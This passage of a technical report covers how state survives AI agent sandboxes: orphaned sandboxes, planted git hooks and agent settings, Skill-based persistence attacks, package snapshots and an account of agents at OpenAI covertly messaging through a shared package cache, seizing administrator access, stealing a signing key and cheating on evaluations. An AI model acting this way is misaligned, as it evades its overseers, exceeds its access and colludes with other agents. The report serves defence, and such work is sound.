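Amazon partly addresses this by comparing results. Sandman retires a sandbox if it gives no result or if its result contradicts an earlier one for the same patch and tests. When the team applied this rule to records of 69,812 gradings, the rule would have caught two of three faulty sandboxes early and prevented three wrong scores. It would also have retired three healthy sandboxes because some tests pass or fail at random. The rule can't detect a fault when there is no earlier result to compare.

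A patch can also carry a problem into a clean sandbox. An earlier agent had used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests, so the training program now excludes such files from the patches it extracts.

Reuse helped only modestly. It reduced the number of sandboxes created per grading by 29% compared with preparing single-use sandboxes in advance, and the check took a median of 0.23 to 0.51 seconds. But reusable sandboxes occupy processors and memory while they wait. When the team replayed eight recorded workloads, creating a new sandbox for each grading used the fewest sandbox-hours.

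Preparing unused sandboxes in advance avoids the risk of residue. In experiments, it reduced the typical wait for a grading sandbox from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 seconds, but raised the total processor time reserved for sandboxes to about 2.5 times the original. The experiments did not show that training became faster overall.

In a separate comparison of six pairs of training runs, Amazon combined checked reuse with a new way of screening tasks and added authentication. The resulting models solved 2.33 percentage points fewer unseen tasks on average. With three changes made at once, the drop can't be attributed to reuse, but the comparison gives no reason to prefer reuse either. Sandman now leaves both reuse and advance preparation off by default.

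### Sandboxes that outlive their callers

A reset that depends on destroying the sandbox fails if nobody destroys it. An orphaned sandbox can keep its processes, network access and credentials after the program that requested it has stopped using it, while the operator believes the session is over.

In one of Amazon's stress tests, a training job created 13,516 sandboxes for agents and deleted 7,612 of them. The other 5,904 remained until Kubernetes removed them when the job shut down. The job had places for only 1,723 agents, so at least 4,181 of the remaining sandboxes were unused. Amazon estimates that the episode wasted up to 1,347 hours of GPU time.

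Yan and colleagues identify three causes, and Sandman now handles each one differently:

| Cause | Why the sandbox survived | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| The caller cancels or times out during creation | Kubernetes finishes creating the sandbox, but nobody is waiting for it | Sandman keeps responsibility for the request, then deletes the late sandbox or saves it for another caller |
| Kubernetes returns an error after accepting the request | The caller assumes that no sandbox exists | Sandman looks it up by name and deletes it if a unique request identifier matches |
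| A deletion fails, or the reply gets lost | The caller assumes that the deletion worked | Sandman repeats the request until Kubernetes confirms it |

The request identifier prevents one request from deleting another owner's sandbox. Amazon also tried a simpler version that deleted the named sandbox after any error. When two requests used the same name, this version deleted the other owner's sandbox in all 40 trials.

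As a fallback, Sandman marks each sandbox as belonging to the training job, so Kubernetes deletes the sandbox along with the job's pod. This happens only when the job ends, which may be days later.

Amazon tested the final version of Sandman against a simulated Kubernetes service, interrupting requests 1,000 times across 25 points. No sandbox lost its owner, and 25 trials on a real cluster left none behind. However, Sandman can lose a pending deletion if the program managing it stops, and it does not search periodically for sandboxes without an owner. Other systems may do worse. In a cancellation test, OpenSandbox left 191 sandboxes running after 215 cancelled requests, though Amazon had raised their maximum lifetime from the usual ten minutes to four hours.

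That lifetime limit is itself a useful safeguard. If the platform enforces it whatever the caller does, a sandbox that the caller failed to delete will still be destroyed when it reaches the limit.

The same problem occurs on a smaller scale inside a sandbox. An older version of Sandman could leave a command's child processes running after the command timed out. The current version ends the whole process group, but a child that has started its own session can keep running. Sandman's reuse check finds and stops such a process, and destroying the sandbox would also stop it.

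### Choosing between a fresh machine and reuse

The choice between reusing a machine and starting a new one should depend mainly on how much loss a wrong result would cause. Let *q* be the chance that reuse causes a wrong result, *L* the loss from that result, and *s* the saving from not starting a new machine. Reuse is worthwhile only if *q* × *L* is less than *s*.

For example, if a ready sandbox saves about six seconds and *q* were 3.4%, reuse would be worthwhile only if a wrong result were less harmful than about three minutes of waiting. If *q* were 0.1%, the limit would be about 100 minutes. The 3.4% figure is an upper bound for tasks rather than an estimate for each grading, so the true limit is probably higher than three minutes. Still, saving six seconds matters little if the result decides whether a company releases a piece of software.

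This calculation assumes that errors happen by chance. If the previous session read untrusted material or ran unknown code, an attacker may have deliberately left the kind of residue that the check misses, and an average error rate is a poor measure of that risk. In Amazon's test, the plain reset failed after every deliberate poisoning.

An operator should therefore start a new virtual machine from a trusted image whenever the next session belongs to a different user, has access to more valuable secrets, or produces a result that would be hard to check or undo. Training scores are often results of this kind, because a wrong score can change a model's weights. Reusing a virtual machine is reasonable for repeated work by the same user on trusted code, such as running a test suite after each edit, if somebody will notice a strange result and can rerun the tests on a fresh machine.

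## Repositories the agent can write to

A branch that a coding agent pushes remains even after a perfect reset of the sandbox, and later sessions may start from it. An agent fixing the 29 February bug can edit the date function, but it can also edit a file that the next session will run before its agent starts work.

### Mounted folders, worktrees and clones

Operators usually give an agent access to a project in one of three ways:

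| Arrangement | Where the agent's edits go | What remains after a reset |
|---|---|---|
| Mounted folder | The developer's own copy, at once | Every edit and deletion, committed or not |
| Mounted Git worktree | A separate folder that shares the developer's Git data | Every edit in that folder, and any change to the shared Git data |
| Fresh clone | The sandbox's own disk | Only the commits the agent pushed |

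A mounted folder exposes the developer's own files to the agent's mistakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports of actual harm or working attacks, 40% of those that mentioned recovery involved data that nobody could fully restore, and in 68% of those that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. An operator therefore can't count on the agent to notice a problem. These figures don't show how often agents lose data, because people are more likely to report a disaster than a small mistake.

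A Git worktree is an extra working folder attached to an existing repository. Developers use worktrees to let several agents work on different branches without overwriting each other's files. The worktrees share one commit history and, by default, one set of Git settings and hooks. An agent needs write access to some of this shared data to make a commit, so worktrees do little to protect the developer's repository from the agents.

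A fresh clone is easier to check because the operator has to inspect only the pushed commits, but unfinished work disappears with the sandbox.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, such as a command that also deleted files. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent took the change to be part of the task, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS (99%) and interrupted the user less. Staging makes a live mount more like a clone, but it helps only if the user reads the changes before accepting them.

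### Changes that a diff does not show

Git keeps its own data in a hidden directory called `.git`. The directory contains Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at events such as a commit. These are separate from the hooks that an agent program runs. The directory also contains Git's settings, which can specify other programs for Git to run.

Git does not commit these files, so they do not appear in normal diffs or pull requests, and cloning a repository does not copy them. A Git hook that an agent plants in its own clone is deleted with the sandbox, but one planted in a mounted repository stays on the developer's computer and runs there, outside the sandbox, the next time the developer triggers it.

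MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), an entry in a public list of software vulnerabilities, describes this problem in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Before version 2.5, an agent manipulated by a prompt injection could write to the `.git` settings and hooks. Git would later run the planted commands outside the sandbox without asking the user.

An operator who mounts a repository can make the hooks directory and the settings file read-only and leave the rest of `.git` writable, so the agent can still commit. With a worktree, these files are in the main repository's `.git` directory, so the operator has to protect them there. It is simpler to let the agent push from a clone and have the developer fetch the branch, because Git transfers the commits but not the hooks or settings.

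Some projects commit their Git hook scripts and activate them with a package install script. Every clone includes those scripts, and a reviewer can see them in the diff.

### Committed files that later run or instruct

Many other committed files take effect without anybody deliberately opening them:

| Kind of file | Example | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` | The agent reads it at the start of a session |
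| Agent settings and hooks | `.claude/settings.json` | The agent program runs the hooks at set events |
| Tool-server declaration | `.mcp.json` | The agent program starts the listed servers, which give the agent extra tools |
| Skill | A folder in `.claude/skills/` | The agent loads it when it seems relevant |
| Package install script | An entry in `package.json` | The package manager runs it during installation |
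| Test configuration | `conftest.py` | The test program loads it before the tests |
| Build file | `Makefile` | The build tool follows it |
| Editor task | `.vscode/tasks.json` | The editor can run it when a developer opens the folder |

Workflow files, which start CI jobs, work in a similar way.

Some of these files are harder to review than they look. A Skill consists of an instruction file and, optionally, scripts and other material. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that an agent program puts the name and description of every installed Skill into the system prompt, even if the agent never uses the Skill. Both are in the instruction file's short header, so a reviewer who skims the header may miss the text that reaches the most sessions. When the agent runs a Skill's script, the model normally receives only the output, not the code.

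Blocking one trigger doesn't necessarily block others. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* describes a malicious package that used a less familiar kind of install script. The package manager ran this script for dependencies fetched from Git even if the user had blocked the usual kind.

Attackers have already spread malware through such files. *Your Agents Answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) analyses a worm that used a stolen GitHub token to commit agent and editor settings to every repository the token could write to. Some of these settings ran commands when a developer started an agent session or opened the folder. Fogel, whose analysis was published by a security vendor, reports that the worm reached 73 Microsoft repositories in June 2026.

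Another worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, planted an editor task and a Claude Code hook in up to 50 branches of each repository, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Mini Shai-Hulud weaponizes tasks.json files*. Cleaning only the main branch would leave the copies in other branches, and a session started from an old branch could run one of them. Malware wrote the files in both attacks, but an agent with the same push access could also write them.

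### What a new virtual machine takes from the repository

Anthropic's guide to cloud environments includes a table of what carries over from a developer's setup into a cloud session. In condensed form:

| Item | Does it reach a new session? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The repository's `CLAUDE.md` and rules | Yes | Part of the clone |
| Hooks in the repository's settings | Yes | Part of the clone |
| Tool servers in the repository's `.mcp.json` | Yes | Part of the clone |
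| The repository's Skills, agents and commands | Yes | Part of the clone |
| Plugins declared in the repository's settings | Yes | Claude Code installs them when the session starts |
| The organisation's server-managed settings | Yes | Claude Code fetches them from Anthropic |
| Instructions and settings in the developer's home directory | No | They stay on the developer's machine |
| Tool servers the developer added only locally | No | They are not in the repository |
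| Static tokens and browser-based logins | No | Cloud sessions have no dedicated store for secrets and do not support these logins |

Suppose the agent that fixed the date bug also added a hook to install its extra testing package at the start of every session:

1. The agent commits the hook along with the fix and pushes its branch.
2. Anthropic discards the virtual machine.
3. A developer merges the branch, or starts another session from it.
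4. Anthropic starts a new virtual machine and clones the repository, including the settings file.
5. Claude Code launches and runs the hook.

Although the reset worked, the new machine still ran a hook command that the previous agent had written. This hook may be useful, but a harmful one would also persist after a reset.

Claude Code also runs these hooks when a developer resumes an old session. They run in local sessions too, so a hook written by an agent in the cloud can run on a developer's laptop, with access to files that were never in the cloud sandbox. Anthropic shows how to make a hook's script exit unless it is running in the cloud, but an attacker would leave that check out.

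Developers who want their own configuration in cloud sessions have to commit it to the repository, as Anthropic advises. This makes changes to the `.claude` folder routine, so a harmful one may stand out less.

### CVE-2025-59536 and the trust dialog

On a developer's own computer, Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a project folder before it starts work there. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of the security company Check Point, report three ways a repository's settings could undermine this check. Anthropic had fixed all three before publication.

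| Setting | What went wrong | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Hooks | Commands ran as soon as the user accepted the dialog, which had not warned about them | A clearer warning, August 2025 |
| Tool servers (CVE-2025-59536) | The repository could approve its own servers, and their start-up commands ran before the user could answer | No server starts before the user approves, September 2025 |
| API address (CVE-2026-21852) | Claude Code could send the user's API key to an attacker's server before the user answered | No requests before the user accepts, December 2025 |

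*Towards Secure Agent Skills* gives 1.0.111 as the version that fixed CVE-2025-59536. It also includes the hook flaw in that CVE and says the hooks ran before the dialog appeared, but Donenfeld and Vanunu's first-hand account says the hook ran only after they had clicked to proceed.

Claude Code's fix for hooks was a better warning, so hooks still run once the user accepts the dialog. A developer will probably accept it for their own team's project, which also allows any hook that an earlier agent committed to run. Updating Claude Code stops a repository from bypassing the user's decision, but the user still has to know what the repository contains.

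### How often agents leave something behind

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* sorts attacks that use Skills into seven categories and 19 scenarios. The two scenarios in its persistence category are a Skill adding harmful text to an instruction file and a Skill changing the agent's configuration. The taxonomy draws on published incidents and an analysis of how Skills work, so it shows which attacks are possible but not how often agents comply with them.

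*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 155 cases built from 47 ordinary tasks. The user's request was always harmless, but the researchers had altered a Skill and often other files the agent would consult. After each run, a program checked the agent's output for signs of the unwanted behaviour. The researchers tested nine combinations of agent program and model.

The attacks succeeded least often against Opus 4.6 in Claude Code (15.5% of cases) and most often against GLM-5.1 in Codex (50.3%). The agent program made a large difference, since the rate for GLM-5.1 was only 33.5% in Claude Code. Newer models have come out since these tests, so current rates may differ.

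In one case, the user asks the agent to repair a failing build. A planted policy note and an altered Skill tell the agent to leave a reusable helper script in the repository, supposedly so that later reviewers can run the same tests. The attack counts as successful if the agent creates a working script, lists it in a small registry file and mentions that registry in its notes for reviewers.

This was one of four cases that Jin and colleagues classed as persistent footholds. Between one and three of them succeeded against each combination of program and model, for a total of 22 successes in 36 attempts (61%). Four cases are too few to rank the systems. The helper script only ran the project's tests, so a success means that the agent left behind a program the user hadn't asked for, not that the program did any harm. The risk is that somebody changes what the script does after people have got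 used to running it.

An agent that completes the user's task may also have carried out an attack. Jin and colleagues found that attacks succeeded in 24.2% to 53.6% of the runs that fully completed the user's task, depending on the system. A branch that fixes the bug and passes every test could easily contain malicious changes too.

The researchers also tried two defences on 60 of the cases. Giving Codex separate, trusted safety instructions reduced the number of successful attacks, but Codex also completed fewer tasks. Guardrails for Claude Code blocked several risky actions without lowering the overall success rate. An operator therefore needs limits that work even when the agent has been misled.

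### Limiting what the agent can change

A coding agent has to edit the project, so the operator can't make all of it read-only. The operator can still protect instruction files, agent settings and Git hooks, which few bug fixes need to change. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* recommends mounting configuration files read-only and requiring the user to confirm any change. It also recommends using checksums to detect changes made since the operator last approved a file.

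A read-only rule can fail if the protected file doesn't exist yet. NVD's *CVE-2026-25725*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes this flaw in Claude Code's sandbox before version 2.1.2. The sandbox protected one settings file but not another, `settings.json`, if that file was missing at start-up. Malicious code could create it in the writable parent folder and add a hook, which then ran with the host's privileges when Claude Code restarted. Making the whole parent folder read-only prevents this. The team's other tools need the same protection, because securing Claude Code's folder doesn't protect against a malicious editor task.

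Many agent programs have their own lists of protected paths, but a rule that covers only the program's editing tool doesn't stop a shell command from changing the same file. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, shell commands got around restrictions on built-in tools. The filesystem or the service that hosts the repository should enforce the rule instead.

Another option is to restrict where the agent can push. Anthropic routes GitHub traffic from its cloud sessions through a proxy that allows `git push` only to the session's current branch. This would stop an agent from using that command to plant a hook in 50 branches. The proxy still allows operations on pull requests, so the repository needs its own rule against merging without approval. Any separate GitHub token the user supplies enters the virtual machine unchanged, and scripts there can use it directly, so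 it should have as few permissions as possible.

A branch restriction also does not protect people who check out the branch. A developer who does so to try the date fix gets the branch's hooks, editor tasks and install scripts too. It is safer to read the diff on GitHub first and then test the branch in a disposable sandbox.

An operator can also load agent settings and instructions only from a trusted branch, usually the main one. An agent can then propose a new hook, but no session will run it until somebody merges the change. Until then, the hook does not meet the third condition for persistence, the later read. This approach is less useful for install scripts, test configuration and build files, which often have to match the code on the branch. Server-managed settings put policy outside the repository, but Claude Code ordinarily runs their hooks in addition to the repository's own.

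If someone merges a harmful change into the trusted branch, every session that loads its settings from that branch receives it, so the protection depends on the review before the merge.

### How well reviewers catch harmful changes

Many changes written by agents get little visible human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in popular repositories. Its counts imply that about 12,975 received a recorded review:

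| Who reviewed | Pull requests | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Only agents | 7,625 | 59% |
| Agents and people | 4,034 | 31% |
| Only people | 1,316 | 10% |

(The paper gives 40.34% for the mixed group, which doesn't match its own counts.) People therefore left a recorded review on about 16% of all pull requests. Some maintainers may have read the code without commenting, so the share that people reviewed is probably higher. But 28% of the human comments were instructions to an agent rather than assessments of the code.

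When people do review AI-generated code, they seem to put in at least as much effort as usual. Zhong, Noei and colleagues found in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that the study covered 278,790 review conversations. More rounds could mean closer scrutiny, or just that the code needed more corrections.

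In the same study, developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions that agents made in reviews, compared with 56.5% of those from people, which is a reason for caution about leaving review to agents. Some of the rejected suggestions were presumably wrong, but developers can also miss a correct warning among many poor ones.

Review also misses security flaws. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' security patches often repeated a few known weaknesses, such as injection flaws, and that maintainers merged many of these patches anyway. Reviewers rejected other patches over minor issues. The security flaws were probably accidental, and a deliberately disguised change should be harder to spot.

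These studies cover review activity and flaws in submitted code, but they do not measure how often a reviewer would notice a planted hook. Security researchers Donenfeld and Vanunu think such changes get less attention than ordinary code because developers see configuration files as background information about a project rather than as something that runs. This is their judgement, not a measurement, but it fits the way the worms spread.

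Projects can make review more demanding. Some allow AI assistance but require contributors to disclose it and a person to take responsibility. Research cited in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that adopting such a policy was associated with more disclosure and longer review discussions, although projects that adopt one may already have had more careful reviewers.

A more targeted rule requires a named person to approve any pull request that changes files that are automatically run or loaded as agent instructions. GitHub supports this through its code owners feature, which assigns reviewers to particular paths. In most projects, an agent's hooks change rarely enough that the reviewer can examine each change as carefully as a new program. Package and build files change much more often, so a tool that highlights new or altered commands is helpful for reviewing them.

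Even a careful reviewer can approve only what is in the pull request. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes how researchers at Air Security submitted a malicious Skill to an open-source community repository in June 2026, and the maintainers reviewed and merged it. The Skill's files contained nothing harmful, but they told agents to consult documentation at an outside address. The researchers later put their attack there and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. A reviewer who finds a link to outside instructions should ask for the text to be copied into the repository, so that later changes to it also go through review.

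## Environment snapshots and shared package caches

A merged change can also reach later sessions through the copies that operators keep to save time. Installing a project's dependencies may take longer than the fix itself. In the forum thread *How to properly utilize Codex VM cache*, a developer reports that full setup of one app often took 13 minutes or more, so a change of a few lines took about 15 minutes. To avoid repeating this work, operators keep a snapshot of a disk with everything installed or a cache of downloaded packages. Both are meant to outlast the sandbox, so their safety depends on who can write to them and when.

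### What Anthropic and OpenAI save

Anthropic and OpenAI both take their snapshots after the setup script finishes and before the agent starts. The table is based on OpenAI's documentation from June 2026 and Anthropic's from July 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of the snapshot | Roughly seven days | Up to 12 hours |
| What triggers an earlier rebuild | A change to the setup script or the allowed network hosts | A change to the setup script, maintenance script, environment variables or secrets |
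| Manual reset | None described | A "Reset cache" button |
| What runs when a session starts from it | Session-start hooks | An optional maintenance script |
| Sharing | Administrators can share an environment's configuration with the whole organisation | On Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to the environment shares its cache |

The vendor saves the disk before the agent starts work, so the snapshot doesn't include the agent's changes. If the agent fixing the 29 February bug installs an extra testing package, the next session won't have it. Anthropic's snapshot also leaves out running programs, so if the setup script started a database, each session has to start it again.

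The setup script can still leave a secret behind if it copies one into a file, such as a package manager's login settings, before Codex removes the stored secrets. Files from the setup phase clearly remain, because OpenAI tells users who want a variable to reach the agent to write it to a shell start-up file. A secret in a leftover file would presumably become part of the cached container, and every agent started from that container could read it. The setup script should therefore delete any file containing a secret before it ends.

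### How merged code can enter a snapshot

Saving the disk early keeps out the current agent's changes, but an earlier agent's changes can still get in through the repository, which both OpenAI and Anthropic clone before they run the setup script. Many setup scripts contain a command such as `npm install`, which reads the project's list of packages and runs their install scripts. The following could therefore happen:

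1. An agent adds a package or an install script to its branch.
2. A reviewer merges the branch.
3. The old snapshot expires, and the vendor builds a new one from the updated repository.
4. The setup script installs the project's dependencies, which runs the agent's addition.
5. The vendor saves the disk, and later sessions start from it.

This is an inference from the documented order of the steps, not a reported attack. If it did happen, the merged code could have more access than the agent that wrote it, because Codex's setup phase has internet access and secrets that the agent normally lacks.

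Codex builds its snapshot from the default branch, so somebody has to merge a change before it can affect the snapshot. Anthropic runs the setup script whenever a session starts and no snapshot exists. If that session uses an unmerged branch, the script might run unmerged code, and later sessions in the same environment might start from the resulting snapshot.

Reverting the merge probably wouldn't clean the snapshot, because neither vendor lists repository changes as a trigger for a rebuild. Codex checks out the right branch when a session starts, but switching branches normally doesn't change packages installed in folders that Git ignores. After reverting a harmful change, a Codex user should therefore reset the cache, though the reset affects everyone who shares it. A Claude Code user can force a rebuild by editing the setup script.

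Anthropic recommends the setup script for general tools and a session-start hook for project dependencies. This also improves security because each session installs the project's packages on its own copy of the disk, so reverting a bad package takes effect at the next new session. However, sessions start more slowly because the hook runs every time.

Snapshots also change how long a malicious public package can cause harm. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI was available for about an hour. Suppose a project would have installed it automatically, starts *r* sessions an hour and rebuilds its snapshot once every 168 hours (a week). Without a snapshot, about *r* sessions install the package. With one, the rebuild has a 1 in 168 chance of falling in that hour, but if it does, about 168*r* sessions start with the package installed. The average number of affected sessions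 is the same, but snapshots make an incident rarer and much larger. Removing the package from PyPI also doesn't protect sessions that start from the saved copy, so an operator who hears of a malicious release should rebuild every snapshot made while it was available.

### OpenAI's shared package store

A vendor's snapshot is complete before any agent starts. But in OpenAI's research environment, agents could write to a shared package store while they worked, which let them pass information between runs for months in 2026.

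OpenAI gave each run its own container. The containers were not supposed to contact public package sites, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores packages and fetches missing ones from elsewhere. This let agents install software with less direct contact with the internet. However, many runs shared the same Artifactory instance and credential, so discarding a container did not remove anything its agent had put in Artifactory.

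| Date in 2026 | What happened in the store |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent wrote the first known stray file |
| 12 May | An agent left the first message for other agents |
| 17 June | Agents were exchanging messages on a second Artifactory instance |
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator access and created two administrator accounts |
| 4–6 July | The store failed under the agents' activity, and OpenAI rebuilt it |
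| 8 July | Messages returned as directory names |
| 13 July | Agents stole the key that the store used to sign login tokens |
| 19 July | Agents running a different model found leftover key material and regained administrator access |
| 20 July | OpenAI disabled 311 repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts |

The first message came from an agent whose task depended on a missing protein database file. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and wrote "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. The shared credential already let agents write files where other agents could read them, so they didn't need to break in.

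The notes also outlasted the models that wrote them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the events from a talk OpenAI gave in early August. He notes that a model OpenAI began training on 11 June could use messages left by earlier models. (Training itself also carried some of this behaviour forward, as described earlier.)

Willison's timeline dates the agents' first write to the store to 8 May. OpenAI's later report moved this back to 20 April, which means a stray file had been in the store for about three weeks before anybody left a message. The store normally receives many files, and nobody was looking for unexpected ones.

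The administrator accounts of 26 June were a more serious kind of surviving state. Artifactory keeps its own list of users, so the accounts would have remained even if OpenAI had destroyed every sandbox. Over the following days, agents also installed plugins that let them run commands inside Artifactory.

### Why the messages returned after the rebuild

The outage on 4 July led OpenAI's responders to the unauthorised account, repositories and plugins. They took the store offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July they brought a new version online. They also removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the kinds of request agents could make.

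*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside account. The investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI told them that the new store started with an empty cache and that the change erased every earlier message on the message board.

According to OpenAI, agents left the first new message at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, less than 63 hours after the rebuilt store came online. Wijk and colleagues date the start of the main board to about 23:00, roughly five hours after agents began using a smaller one. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct many of their times, which may explain the difference. On either account, the rebuild kept the store free of messages for less than three days. OpenAI had restarted its cybersecurity evaluations only on 7 July.

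The new board worked because Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate. Permission to install packages was enough to let agents create directories in a shared part of the cache, and a directory's name could hold a short message. On the smaller board, agents requested web pages with made-up names, and the cache stored those names, so even a read request could leave a message. Agents could therefore still leave messages after OpenAI took away the shared credential.

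OpenAI also appears to have treated the problem mainly as a break-in. One internal team saw agents using the message board on 26 May, and on-call staff saw it again in late June. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand how much the communication mattered when it rebuilt the store. Closing the security hole and revoking credentials are sensible responses to an intruder with administrator access, but they don't prevent ordinary users from leaving notes for one another.

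JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that repair speed is now the leading factor in security, and points out that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Quick patches matter against attacks like the one on 26 June, but they would not have prevented either board, because agents built the one in May without exploiting any vulnerability and needed only ordinary permissions for the one in July. JFrog comes closer to the underlying problem when it observes that agents can use a leftover upload credential as shared memory.

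### What the agents kept in the store

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents left more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. These agents were a small fraction of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, but the board grew quickly. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 times.

The investigators examined about 20 million entries from that part of the cache. Roughly 1.2 million held messages or pieces of files. In a sample of the others, fewer than 5% looked like the result of ordinary package use, and most seemed related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks. An operator could have noticed this by comparing the cache's contents with the packages the tasks needed, without reading any messages.

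These figures are approximate. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the incident. OpenAI also copied the board's contents on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access and might have been able to edit them. The investigators found failed attempts to delete messages but no successful ones.

The board let one agent continue another's work, even though OpenAI had given them separate containers. The agent that started the board had concluded that its own task was impossible. About ten hours later, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and asked for its predecessor's notes. The first agent posted a file of its findings, and the new agent skipped an inspection that the first had already done.

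Agents also passed on access to outside systems. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them on the board, where agents in later evaluations could use them.

The board also helped agents continue after their own containers reset. During the evaluations, some containers crashed and returned to an earlier state. The agent's context was rolled back too, so the agent forgot its most recent actions. Its messages stayed in the store, however, and some agents seem to have saved notes there to prepare for resets. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that found messages it had written but did not remember sending.

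After 13 July, another group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted a method the earlier agents had developed for proving who had written a message.

### The signing key and the final cleanup

Artifactory accepts any login token signed with its private key, so anyone who has the key can create new administrator tokens. On 13 July, agents regained control of Artifactory through a new vulnerability and stole this key.

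Six days later, agents in a separate run found stored key material, the means to decrypt it and code for making tokens. Earlier agents had left these files in a part of the cache that anyone could read without logging in. The new agents used them to create an administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. They were running a different model from the one behind most of the earlier activity, so the files were enough for them to do this without remembering the theft or having learned the method in training.

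OpenAI notes that these agents did not need to maintain an implant, meaning hidden software that keeps a way in open. Before 19 July, a search for malware or suspicious accounts could therefore have missed the danger, which was a cached copy of a key that still worked. As with any exposed secret, the operator has to replace the key as well as delete the copy.

OpenAI detected the new activity on 19 July. Early on 20 July, its responders disabled the 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed the 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They wiped the machines they knew to be compromised and began rebuilding the surrounding cluster, including its database and storage.

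OpenAI also blocked the research sandboxes from reaching Artifactory, and later removed it from that environment. The rebuild of 6 July had erased the agents' messages but left a shared place to write new ones. Removing Artifactory took that place away, though agents might still find another shared service. Wijk and colleagues saw agents exchange some files through outside sites and Hugging Face datasets.

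### Safer package caches and what they cost

Most operators will still want a package store, so the table compares four ways to make one safer. The judgements are inferences from the incident, since nobody has tested these designs against the same agents.

| Design | Does it stop messages between runs? | Does it stop a substituted package? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A read-only mirror that a separate job fills | Yes, if requests leave no visible trace | Yes, unless the job itself fetches a bad package | Some packages will be missing |
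| A separate cache for each run | Yes | No, but it limits the harm to one run | Repeated downloads |
| Checking content by hash | No | Yes, if the expected hash is trustworthy | Somebody has to update the hashes |
| A download-only credential for each run | Only those sent as ordinary uploads | Only those sent as ordinary uploads | A service to issue and revoke credentials |

A read-only mirror contains packages that a separate program has downloaded in advance. If an agent requests anything else, the mirror returns an error and stores nothing that another agent can see. A pull-through cache instead fetches missing packages on request and keeps a copy. It can also become a route to the internet, as Artifactory did for OpenAI's agents. A read-only mirror removes that route because it never fetches anything for an agent.

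The mirror should also show every run the same catalogue. Some of OpenAI's agents first realised that others were working in parallel because the cache showed which packages the others had fetched.

However, an agent may need a package that the mirror lacks. Missing tools made OpenAI's models more likely to probe their surroundings, so a mirror with too few packages could encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. An operator can reduce this risk by giving agents a way to report a missing package and stop work. A person or an automated check can then decide whether to add the package. Other agents should not be able to read these reports, because that would give agents another way to leave messages for each other.

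Giving each run its own cache avoids most of these restrictions. The agent can fetch what it needs, and the operator deletes the cache along with the sandbox. The drawback is that runs download the same packages repeatedly. If 20,000 runs each download 500 megabytes, the total is 10 terabytes. A compromise is to keep common packages in a shared read-only layer and give each run a temporary layer for everything else. If the shared layer covers 90% of the data, the runs download only one terabyte in total. The operator still needs to limit network access, because a separate cache does not stop a run from reaching the internet.

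Some operators may prefer one cache per project. This reduces downloads, but sessions on the same project can affect each other. That may be acceptable if the sessions serve the same people and have access to the same secrets, because they already share a repository. It would be a poor choice for evaluations, where notes left by one run can spoil the next run's result.

Hash checks can detect when one file has been substituted for another. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so changing the file changes the hash. Starting on 9 July, agents in one evaluation stored their own container image under a trusted image's name to try to make the system they had been told to attack run it. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that anything had run the image. If the system had requested images by hash instead of by name, it could have recognised the substitute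 and refused it.

The hash check must happen where the package or image is used, because an agent that controls the cache can change anything the cache returns. The expected hashes also need protection. Many projects keep them in a lockfile, a committed list of exact package versions, and an agent that can edit this file could approve its own substitute package. Reviewers should therefore examine lockfile changes as carefully as changes to install scripts. Hash checking adds ongoing work because every upgrade needs a new hash, including upgrades to indirect dependencies.

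A malicious package matches its own hash, so checking hashes helps only if someone recorded the hash of a good version. Hash checks also don't stop agents from leaving each other messages in a shared cache, because agents can read the messages without installing anything.

Individual credentials make misuse easier to trace and stop than a shared credential does. If each run has a download-only credential that expires when the run ends, the operator can see which run made a request and cut off that run alone. However, the operator must also maintain the service that issues the credentials, and if that service fails, no run can install packages. OpenAI's experience in July shows that removing a shared credential is not enough if the store lets users leave traces in other ways.

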